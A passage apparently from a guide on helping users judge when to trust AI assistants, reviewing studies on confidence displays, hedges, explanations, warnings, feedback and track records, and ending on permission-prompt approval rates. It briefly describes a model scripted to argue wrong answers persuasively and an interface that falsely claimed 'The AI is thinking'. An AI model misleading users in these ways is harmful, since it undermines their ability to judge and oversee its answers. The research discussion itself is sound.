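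A benchmark of 92 is the score of an ideal chooser who always knows who is right, but the information on screen may not reveal that. Guo and colleagues treat this kind of score as an upper bound. They calculate a lower benchmark by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group.

They applied the method to the experiment by Bansal and co-authors, using its questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. Nearly all of the participants' lost performance came from misjudging which questions to accept the AI's advice on. The original study had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow it too often, but this lowered their performance very little, so persuading them to trust it less in general would have made almost no difference.

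In an earlier hotel-review experiment, by contrast, the benchmark was barely higher than the baseline, because the AI was so much better than the participants that even someone who chose ideally between their answers and the AI's would have gained little from theirs. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy had a lower discrimination loss than those who saw highlighted words, but a similar reliance loss.

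## Presenting confidence and advice to users

Users need evidence about each answer to judge when to follow an assistant, and a team has to decide how to show that evidence. Confidence can appear as a number, a label such as "high", or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". It can accompany every answer or only the doubtful ones, with or without an explanation, and before or after users give their own answer. Most experiments on these choices found that the display changed how much people relied on the assistant, but far fewer found that it improved people's decisions.

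### Number, label or phrase

A team should show recalibrated confidence in whichever format it picks. In the invented sample of 200 outputs, those stated at 99% confidence were right about 97% of the time, those at 95% about 92%, and those at 90% about 80%. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, showed confidence as "correct N times out of 10", because earlier research suggested that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. Counting out of 10 is too coarse for an assistant that rarely errs, since 97% rounds to 10 out of 10, so "97 out of 100" is safer.

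Labels are quicker to read than numbers, but people disagree about where "high" begins. One earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium. The checking rule gives a better boundary. In the earlier example, when the loss from a wrong output was 250, outputs stated at 95% were worth checking and those stated at 99% were not, so the boundary between labels should fall between 95% and 99%. When the loss was 500, every output in the sample was worth checking, so all of them should get the same label. A label suits only one threshold, so a number works better when users have different losses.

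Phrases are the hardest way of expressing confidence to control. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Few writers would expect a 32-point gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident". The percentages are all multiples of four, so each probably comes from a small number of responses. A team that prefers phrases should choose two or three, tie each to a range of recalibrated confidence, and stop the assistant from using any others.

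### When labels match the answers and when they mislead

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then revise their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on 10 puzzles, which was better than people did alone in a pilot, where they got about 26% right.

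On 15 puzzles the label was high or low, which gave four combinations.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | "Calibrated" | "Miscalibrated" |
| **Low confidence** | "Miscalibrated" | "Calibrated" |

Eight puzzles were "calibrated" in this sense and seven "miscalibrated". The other five had a medium label, to make the assistant more believable.

Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first and final answers on the calibrated puzzles (95% interval 18 to 23), and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4). The researchers' score for appropriate reliance was 0.47 on the calibrated puzzles and 0.25 on the miscalibrated ones. It counts decisions in which the person ended up right despite wrong advice, or switched from a wrong answer to right advice. If the person and the advice agreed from the start, the decision counts only if the person's confidence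 rose when both were right or fell when both were wrong. Someone who was already certain of a right answer, and stayed certain when the advice agreed, adds nothing to the score, so 0.47 is not as poor as it looks and is not comparable with RAIR or RSR.

Most of the harm came from low-confidence labels on correct advice. Fregosi and colleagues found that when people started with a wrong answer and received correct advice, the ratio of keeping their answer to switching was 0.54 if the advice was labeled high confidence and 6.29 if it was labeled low. High-confidence labels on wrong advice also did harm, but less. When people started with the correct answer and received wrong advice, the ratio of switching to keeping was 0.46 with a high label and 0.14 with a low one, so they kept their answer more often than not even when the label was high.

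Calibration usually describes many answers given at the same confidence, not a single answer, but this study called individual puzzles "calibrated" if the confidence label matched the outcome. Among the calibrated puzzles, a high label always meant right advice, which is perfect discrimination, while among the miscalibrated ones the ranking was exactly reversed. The design therefore varied discrimination along with calibration, and the results of 20 points and 2 compare an ideal signal with a reversed one. A team that only recalibrates its assistant's confidence should expect a much smaller gain, because recalibration leaves the ranking unchanged.

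Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves. Participants' ratings would not have revealed the problem, because they rated calibrated and miscalibrated advice as almost equally useful (2.21 and 2.09 on a four-point scale). They did rate advice as more useful when the label was high (2.48) than when it was low (1.87).

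### Percentages that are ten points out

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing calibration on its own. In its first experiment, 126 people guessed which of three cities a photo showed, saw an AI's suggestion and its stated confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its stated confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

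| Average stated confidence | Adoption rate of advice | Gain in accuracy (points) | Users who noticed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 | 28.6% |
| 70% | 57.0% | 11.9 | (none to notice) |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 | 26.2% |

When the stated confidence was ten points too high or too low, users lost about 40% of the benefit they could have had from the advice. Most of them thought the confidence was about right, and their reported trust did not differ significantly between groups.

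In a second experiment with another 126 participants, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of the users with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but they also trusted its predictions less, although these were as accurate as before. Users of the overconfident AI accepted less of its wrong advice but rejected more of its right advice, and their results did not improve. A team that knows its assistant states 99% confidence when it is right 92% of the time should correct the number before displaying it rather than leave users to adjust for it.

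### When a good signal does not improve decisions

Even an accurate confidence display helps only if users have a better way to handle the cases where the AI's confidence is low. In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 72 people predicted from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. On their own, they were right 65% of the time, and the AI was right 75% of the time. When the screen showed the AI's confidence, people switched to its answer much more often if that confidence was above 80%. Without the display, they switched about equally often at every confidence level.

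This is what a designer would hope for, but final decisions were no more accurate. When the AI's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so there were few answers to change. When it was low, the cases were hard for people too, and their answers were no better than the AI's.

In the sample of 200, the 30 outputs stated at 90% confidence were right 80% of the time. By the same arithmetic, pointing them out to users is worthwhile only if users can get more than 80% of them right on their own or can catch the errors by checking. Before building a display, a team can test this by having a few users do the low-confidence items without help.

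### What users infer from an ordinary answer

Most assistants don't show how confident they are, so users judge from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can do this. Participants read a question and a model's answer with its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, taken from its token probabilities. The figures below are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

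| Model | Model's own confidence | Users' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models had a fairly good signal of which answers were wrong, but hardly any of it reached users. Users also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. These models are old, and the researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so about half the multiple-choice answers were wrong. The gap may differ in size for a current assistant on routine work.

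In a second set of experiments, each answer came with a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is A". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). A team that asks its assistant to be thorough may therefore also make it more persuasive.

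Hedges changed people's estimates in the intended direction. Steyvers and colleagues had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the models' confidence. To simulate an assistant whose hedges reflect its confidence, they then kept only the responses in which the two happened to match. In that subset, the calibration and discrimination of users' estimates both moved closer to the model's.

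However, the users' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They were better at judging when to doubt the model, but they didn't have better answers of their own. The same doubt might have been quite useful to someone who could look up the answer.

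### Hedging only on the doubtful answers

An assistant that hedges on everything mostly lowers reliance on all its answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports that in a 2024 study by Kim and co-authors, people were less confident in answers with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" than in confident answers, and less likely to accept them. A hedge is more useful if it appears mainly on wrong answers, and the 2026 study tested how much its usefulness depends on this.

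In the task, a person describes a puzzle piece, and an AI picks one of 24 available pieces and places it. Only the AI can see the available pieces. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of these exchanges and asked whether they would accept each move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions.

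| What the participant saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description plus hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description plus hedges chosen by the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% |

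With the original message, people were as likely to accept a wrong move as a right one. A precise description alone prevented about a quarter of the wrong acceptances, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. It had almost no downside, the least of any improvement in the table, and it needs no confidence estimate. An office assistant can do something similar by stating which file, date or account it used.

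The hedges in the third row helped further, but the researchers placed them using knowledge of which moves were wrong, which no real assistant has. When the hedges were placed according to the AI's own uncertainty, people accepted far fewer right moves and only slightly fewer wrong ones than with the description alone. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong moves shrank from about 21 points to 10. On these moves the AI's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.5, so the hedges fell on right and wrong moves alike, but people still heeded them.

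Another risk of selective flags is that users may assume an answer without a flag is safe. Suppose users of the assistant in the sample now check 60 of the 200 outputs at random and catch 80% of the errors in them. On average, those 60 outputs would contain 4.2 of the 14 errors, and users would catch 3.4.

| How users choose what to check | Outputs checked | Errors among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
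| At random, no flags | 60 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Only outputs flagged for 90% confidence | 30 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Only flagged outputs, but flags are random | 30 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Flags based on the real signal let users catch more errors with half the checks. If the signal is worthless, however, flags halve the number of errors caught, because users stop checking unflagged work. A team should therefore measure the signal's AUROC on its own work before it introduces flags. It should also keep some random checks afterwards, because eight of the 14 errors in the sample would carry no flag.

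### Explanations that users can check

A confidence number gives users a reason to check the AI's advice more closely. An explanation may show them what to check, but the evidence for this is mixed. Zhang and colleagues also tested a chart of how much each detail of a profile contributed to the prediction, and found no effect on when people switched or on their accuracy. Only nine people saw the chart, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

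Explanations did better in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), which recorded 23 experienced quiz players competing in teams with 16 AI agents. On one type of question, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two of the agents, each with a confidence figure and an explanation, and then settled on a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. A randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time.

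Confidence contributed little to this success and only weakly predicted whether teams switched. One of the researchers also watched the recordings and noted what teams cited when they revised an answer: agreement between the agents in 54.8% of these decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, explanations in 4.4% and confidence in 2.2%. The few decisions in which teams followed confidence were right 52.3% of the time. Different people had built the agents, so 90% confidence from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. Anyone who shows two assistants side by side needs to recalibrate each one separately.

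Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. In one round, an agent repeated the team's answer with 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. A player said, "I trust [System 1's] citation more", and the team switched to the less confident agent's answer, which was correct.

The researchers also measured 57 features of the explanations. Explanations for right answers tended to show an understanding of the question and reason coherently, while players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording. Grounding in evidence was the only feature that ranked among the six best predictors of both correctness and players' choices. The study was observational, so agents that cited clues may have been better in other ways too. Even so, asking an assistant to quote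 the clause or figure behind its answer takes little effort, and a user can compare the quotation with the source.

### Before or after the user's own answer

The quiz study also illustrates a hazard of asking people to answer first. Teams rarely missed a right answer from an agent (3.9% of opportunities). But when one agent repeated the team's own wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams stuck with the wrong answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. However, they did not test what teams would have done without answering first, and going with the majority is reasonable if the team and the two agents reach their answers independently.

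In most of the experiments in this section, people answered before seeing the advice, so the results may understate how readily people accept advice they see first. Asking users to answer first makes sense when they know enough to be right in some cases where the assistant is wrong. Otherwise, it takes time and gives them a poor answer that they may then defend.

A team can also show the confidence before the answer, or without it. Half the participants in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI without seeing its prediction. They used its confidence in the same way as those who saw the prediction, which suggests that a confidence figure is enough for that decision. For questions that an agent could answer on its own, the quiz players had a cruder control, which was to mute the agent. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the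 correct answer was "Christ", and its team immediately asked to mute it. Eight of nine teams scored more points per game by muting than the researchers estimate they would have scored with their agents left on.

### Explanations and pauses timed to the user's trust

An explanation that helps a sceptical user can mislead a credulous one. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried to give each kind of user a suitable explanation. Lay people answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses, with advice from a simulated AI that stated its confidence. Each participant did 30 problems, learned the right answer after each, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

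Doctors' trust after one problem predicted their behaviour on the next. They accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then tested three responses to these swings.

- **When trust was below 5,** the AI added a few sentences in support of its answer. In these low-trust moments, underreliance fell by 13% to 31% and the accuracy of final decisions rose by 10% to 19%.
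- **When trust was above 8,** it added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. Overreliance in these moments fell by 10% to 23%, and accuracy rose by 8% to 20%.
- **When trust was above 8,** in a separate test on science questions, people had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice before they could decide. This also reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

Always showing explanations was less effective and sometimes harmful. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none. In another test, the interface showed users with low trust the message "The AI is thinking" for 10 seconds before giving advice, although the AI did no extra reasoning. The delay did not help, so the deception is not justified.

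The supporting explanations may have helped partly by slowing people down, because users who saw one had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. The researchers did not test the wait alone on users with low trust. Each group was also small, with 30 lay people or 20 doctors.

The method also worked with a real language model. When Llama-3.1-8B answered the science questions, accuracy in moments of very low or very high trust rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. Measuring a user's trust is harder. Office workers will not rate their trust after every answer, and they seldom learn at once whether the answer was right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of each session, but no method scored above 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect, at detecting either very low or very high trust. They also acknowledge that high trust may be deserved if the AI is much more accurate than the user.

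### General warnings

Many products put a line such as "AI can make mistakes" under every answer. Because the line never changes, it cannot help users tell one answer from another. At most it can make them more careful or less trusting in general, and it helps only if they respond by checking answers. Suppose an assistant is right 93% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which answers are wrong accepts 95% of them. By the formula in the first section, this user makes the correct call 88.7% of the time. If a warning lowers acceptance to 85% and the user still cannot tell which answers are wrong, that falls to 80.1%.

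*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a study of health information, compared the standard one-line warning with a much more thorough one. Of 500 US adults, 116 saw only the standard line, below five scripted health conversations. The other 384 first worked through a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example of a bad answer and the reason it was bad. Some cards described general risks and others described risks specific to health. Some participants also read how language models produce such errors.

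People who read the cards trusted AI less for health information, averaging 2.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 without the cards. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones, while the explanations of how models work had no clear additional effect. The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI (3.85 with cards and 3.97 without, not a significant difference). Many commented that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

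Everyone in the study saw some kind of warning, so it cannot show whether the standard line has any effect. There is reason to doubt that it does, because among people who saw only the line, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and were most certain that they could judge when to rely on them. The cards narrowed both gaps. Zhou and colleagues measured what people reported and did not have them accept or reject answers that could be graded, so it is unclear whether lower trust meant better reliance.

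A team with a graded sample of answers can write a more useful warning. In the earlier example, the assistant was wrong on 3% of summaries and 20% of calculations. The team could show a warning only on calculations, state the 20% error rate and ask users to redo the calculation. Users would then know which answers to doubt and what to do about them.

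## Giving users feedback on whether the assistant was right

Displays and warnings would matter less if people could learn how reliable an assistant is by using it. Experiments suggest that they can learn this quickly if they find out afterwards which answers were right. Without this feedback, they may keep following an assistant that is wrong every time.

### Five conversations with a scripted assistant

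Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth or a billiard ball is smoother for its size. In the first two experiments, they got 49% right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

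The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, which gave it a track record. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table shows the share of participants who switched to the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

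| Experiment | Feedback | Participant's confidence in own answer | Model always right before | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Low | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Low | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | High | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | High | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | High | 90% | 55% | – |

With feedback, people followed a model with a good record more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, as the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The paper's abstract doesn't say that its four figures come from the third experiment, so a reader could mistake them for averages over all four experiments. They come from 106 people with feedback and 97 without, none of whom had a model that was right half the time.

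The 67% is also an error rate, because everyone who switched in the third experiment gave up a right answer. The last question was always one that the participant had answered correctly, with more confidence than any other, and the model gave an argument for the wrong answer. Feedback cut these mistakes from 48% to 21% when the model had always been wrong, but raised them from 38% to 67% when it had always been right. Averaged over the two kinds of model, people made the mistake about as often with feedback (44%) as without it (43%). They had learned how reliable the model had been, which doesn't help anyone spot the first bad answer from a model with a good record.

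Participants had good reason to switch, though. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, while the adviser had answered four out of four questions correctly. The researchers had picked a question that the participant had got right, but participants could not know that.

### Why reliance starts high

In the fourth experiment, 83% of participants switched their answer in the first conversation if the model disagreed with them, compared with 50% when the adviser was another participant. Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to trust the model more as it proved itself. After four right answers from the model, the figure was 90%, which was not a significant rise. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of a good record, because the adviser was right in about four-fifths of those first conversations but only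 half of the last ones. Measured from a group whose first conversations were right or wrong at random, the rise was from 74% to 90%. A good record probably does make people more likely to switch, but so many switch at the start that there is little room for an increase.

This high start is partly because the model argued well. In the third experiment, some participants got only a one-line hint stating the model's answer, and 17% switched in the last round, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The source's record still affected whether people followed hints. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Conversation seems to raise reliance whatever the record, and people adjust for the record separately.

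People without feedback noticed some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the model disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Yet in the fifth conversation they followed the always-wrong model at least as often as the always-right one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable.

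People may keep taking a model's advice even after firmly concluding that it is unreliable. In the first experiment, people who had seen the model fail four times rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average, but 61% of them still took its advice on a question they were unsure about.

Most participants were students with no financial stake in their answers, and four short conversations gave them a much shorter record to judge the model by than most users have. The model was also instructed to defend wrong answers. An ordinary assistant without that instruction may withdraw a wrong answer when a user objects, which would give users a clue that these participants rarely got.

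### Learning what a confidence figure is worth

The conversations tested whether people learn how good an assistant is overall. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can also learn to correct its stated confidence. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They saw an AI's answer to which colour had the most dots, along with its stated confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. They immediately learned whether their judgement was correct, and earned one cent if it was.

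There were equal numbers of dots in each colour, so the AI's confidence figure was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time in every group, but the meaning of its confidence differed between groups.

| Confidence pattern | When the AI was usually right | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
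| Underconfident | Above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with the overconfident or underconfident AI did as well as those with the standard one. Telling people about the problem had worked less well in the city-photo experiment, where users who knew their AI was overconfident rejected more of its good advice and did no better. The reversed signal was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants failed the researchers' test for learning it, which was getting more than 60% right in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

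Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has three steps.

1. **Convert the figure.** The person turns the stated confidence *c* into their own estimate *v* that the AI is right, using logit(*v*) = *b* + *w* × logit(*c*). Here *b* is baseline trust, which raises or lowers every estimate, and *w* is sensitivity to confidence. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the figure at face value. At *w* = 0 they ignore it, and below zero they read it backwards.
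2. **Compare with the outcome.** Let *g* be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is δ = *g* − *v*.
3. **Adjust.** Baseline trust changes by α × δ, and sensitivity changes by α × δ × logit(*c*). The learning rate α sets the size of the change. It differs between *b* and *w*, and between right and wrong answers.

The first step has the same form as Platt scaling, the curve that a team can fit to recalibrate an assistant's confidence, so participants were in effect doing this recalibration mentally.

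On average, participants started with a trust of *b* = 0.60 and a sensitivity to the AI's stated confidence of *w* = 0.69. When the AI states 90%, a person with these values estimates an 89% chance that it is right. If it is wrong, the prediction error is −0.89. With the overconfident group's learning rates after a wrong answer (0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity), *b* falls to 0.19 and *w* to 0.59, so the person's estimate is 82% the next time the AI states 90%. If the AI had been right, the error would have been 0.11 and the estimate would have risen to 92%.

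A wrong answer therefore lowers the estimate more than a right answer raises it, because the person already expected a right answer. This may be why reliance in the conversations started high and fell mainly after errors. The model also fits what happened without feedback, because if a person never learns the outcome, there is no prediction error and neither number changes.

Over the 50 rounds, baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 in the overconfident group and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 in the underconfident group. In the reversed group, the people who learned ended with a sensitivity of −2.15, meaning they treated higher stated confidence as a sign that the answer was more likely wrong. Those who failed to learn ended at 0.01, so they had stopped using the stated confidence but had not learned to reverse it. After wrong answers, their sensitivity adjusted about a thirtieth as fast as the learners'.

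### Why ordinary work teaches less

The dots experiment was close to ideal for learning. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Its AUROC was above 0.99 before rounding, compared with mostly 0.7 to 0.8 for the real assistants in earlier sections. Participants also saw about 25 errors in 50 rounds. At an error rate of 7%, a user would need feedback on about 360 outputs to see 25 errors.

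Feedback in the experiment was also immediate and complete. Jones and colleagues give several reasons why such feedback is rare elsewhere. People mostly ask about things they don't know, so they have trouble noticing errors. The results of financial or career advice can take years and depend on many other things, and some historical or personal questions never get a settled answer. The lack of feedback is another reason to recalibrate the assistant's confidence before showing it to users.

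### How often users check for themselves

Users could create some feedback themselves by checking answers. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how often users visibly do this in two public collections of real conversations, mostly with ChatGPT but also with Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. They had a language model classify users' replies to 368,644 answers that each contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support (for example, "Are you sure?") or disputed the answer in 28.7% of cases, and carried on in the rest.

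This scrutiny varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned about 71% of answers or more. Of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, 14.0% were in that tenth, compared with 5.2% of those that began with writing, perhaps because faulty code tends to fail when someone runs it and writing has no equivalent test. The odds that a user would check an answer rather than accept it were only 10% higher when the answer expressed uncertainty.

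The answers also gave users little to check them against. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. The first figure is rough, since a reviewer found that about a third of a small sample of the answers counted had been included by mistake. The second may be too low, because the saved records may lack links that users saw on screen.

The 28.7% leaves out answers that got no reply and anyone who checked in a search engine or asked a colleague and then carried on. It includes people who only asked the assistant whether it was sure, which sends the question back to the system that may have made the mistake. Nobody graded the answers, so the study can't show whether users questioned the answers that were wrong. One person lightly audited the labels and agreed with about nine in ten of the replies labelled as checking or disputing, but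 did not look for cases the model had missed.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

If users seldom find out which answers were right, a team can at least tell them how often the assistant is right. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested how people use such a figure. In the first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to see their date again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others got no figure.

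People switched to the model's prediction more often when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. After 20 predictions, they saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone. Over the next 20 predictions, the stated accuracy had a much smaller effect, accounting for 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched, down from 6.1%.

Later experiments varied the accuracy people observed. When the model had been right on only 55% of the first 20 cases, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in reliance between people told it was 60% accurate and people told it was 90% accurate, though they could between those told 50% and 90%. Higher observed accuracy increased reliance regardless of the stated accuracy.

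Twenty cases give only a rough estimate of the model's accuracy, though it seems sensible to give more weight to what one has seen. With 16 of 20 right, the 95% interval runs from 58% to 92%, which includes both 60% and 90%. The stated figures came from 500 cases, which are much better evidence if they resemble the current work. Otherwise the 20 local cases may be better evidence, and a user has no easy way to tell which situation applies.

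Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, added a confidence figure to each prediction in the same task, with 1,224 people. Higher confidence made people believe that a prediction was more likely to be right, but it had no reliable effect on how often they followed it. Stated accuracy did affect how often people followed predictions, and the accuracy they observed had a larger effect. The researchers warn that people may rely too heavily on accuracy observed over a few trials.

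In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people did switch far more often when confidence was above 80%. The two experiments' designs may explain why their results differ. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, each person saw either only figures between 50% and 80% or only figures between 80% and 100%, so nobody could compare a low-confidence prediction with a high-confidence one. Their result is therefore weak evidence against showing confidence that varies from case to case.

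Explaining an accuracy figure more clearly may not be enough to help people use it better. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that familiar analogies made stated accuracy easier to understand but did not necessarily improve reliance or results.

### Keeping a track record

Even experienced users may misjudge an assistant's accuracy if nobody counts its errors. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 pictures where a system had tried to mark every human face. The system was right on 80% of the pictures in every round, but participants' estimates of its accuracy fell between the first round and the third. People who had to correct the marks, not just say whether they were right,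 were more inclined to think the system had got worse.

In another experiment, the system sorted textbook passages by subject, again with a constant accuracy of 80%, and participants thought it was improving. The errors in the pictures were obvious to anyone who looked, so people there misjudged how common the errors were as they went along. Keeping a written count of errors avoids that problem.

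The table shows what such a record could look like for the earlier sample of 200 outputs, with invented dates, typical errors and results for people working alone.

| Task | Assistant wrong | 95% interval | People wrong when working alone | Outputs from | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3 of 100 | 1.0% to 8.5% | 6 of 100 | Sept–Nov 2026 | Omits an exception |
| Look-ups | 3 of 60 | 1.7% to 13.7% | 6 of 60 | Sept–Nov 2026 | Uses an old version of a file |
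| Calculations | 8 of 40 | 10.5% to 34.8% | 2 of 50 | Sept–Nov 2026 | Counts a fee twice |

Each type of task has its own row because error rates differ widely between types, which the overall rate of 7% doesn't show. Very narrow types would each have too few cases for a reliable estimate. An assistant with no errors in 20 outputs could still have an error rate of 16%. Types with so few cases should share a row until the team has graded more.

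Counts let users see how much evidence there is. "95% accurate" looks the same whether it comes from 19 of 20 cases or 475 of 500. Neither speed-dating study tested whether counts stop people from reading too much into a small sample, so the interval is a second safeguard. All the cases should come from the random sample, not from complaints or corrections.

The dates should cover a single version of the assistant. After an update, the team should start new rows and keep the old ones visible but clearly marked as history. The new rows will be nearly empty for the first few weeks, which accurately reflects how little the team knows about the new version.

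The column for people working alone is included because users seem to compare the assistant's performance with their own anyway. Yin and colleagues looked at how individuals changed after the feedback screen, and the results were consistent with people trusting a model more if it has done better than they have. Most people have only a vague idea of their own error rate, so without this column they would have to guess.

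Each row is best placed beside the outputs it describes. Both speed-dating studies showed a reminder of the stated accuracy with every prediction, so the results are little evidence of how users respond to a figure they read once in a training document.

### Sending graded cases back to users

A track record gives averages, but users also need to learn what a wrong output looks like. The team can send each graded case back to the person who used the output, along with that person's decision and the assistant's stated confidence. This is the closest ordinary work comes to the feedback in the experiments, although it arrives days late.

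This feedback is also slow. If a team grades 50 outputs a week and 7% are wrong, it finds three or four errors a week. Someone who gets back five of those 50 cases will see an error about once every three weeks. Sharing every error with the whole team lets each member see about ten times as many.

Practice on old cases is faster still. A new user could judge 50 graded outputs, half of them wrong, and see the answer after each one, as participants did in the dots experiment. But users would learn the wrong error rate from such a set. If an output seems equally likely to be right or wrong in the practice set, one with the same features would be right 93% of the time in real work with a 7% error rate. Users should therefore know how the set was put together, and judge how common errors are from the track record.

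Even a user who knows a reliable assistant's record well will sometimes feel sure of an answer that the assistant contradicts. Participants in the third conversation experiment faced this and had no way to look up the answer. An office worker usually can look it up, and it is worth checking because when a confident user and a reliable assistant disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

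## Reading approval rates

Software can record each time a user accepts or rejects an assistant's proposal. The largest such records come from coding agents, assistants that edit files and run commands on the user's computer. The agent shows a permission prompt before many of these actions, and the approval rate is the share of these prompts that the user approves. Vendors can collect this rate easily, but it is very weak evidence of whether users would stop a harmful action.

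### Two reviewers who both approve 97%

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 2 of them dangerous, and two people each review all of them.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests rejected | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 28 of 998 | 30 of 998 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 0% |

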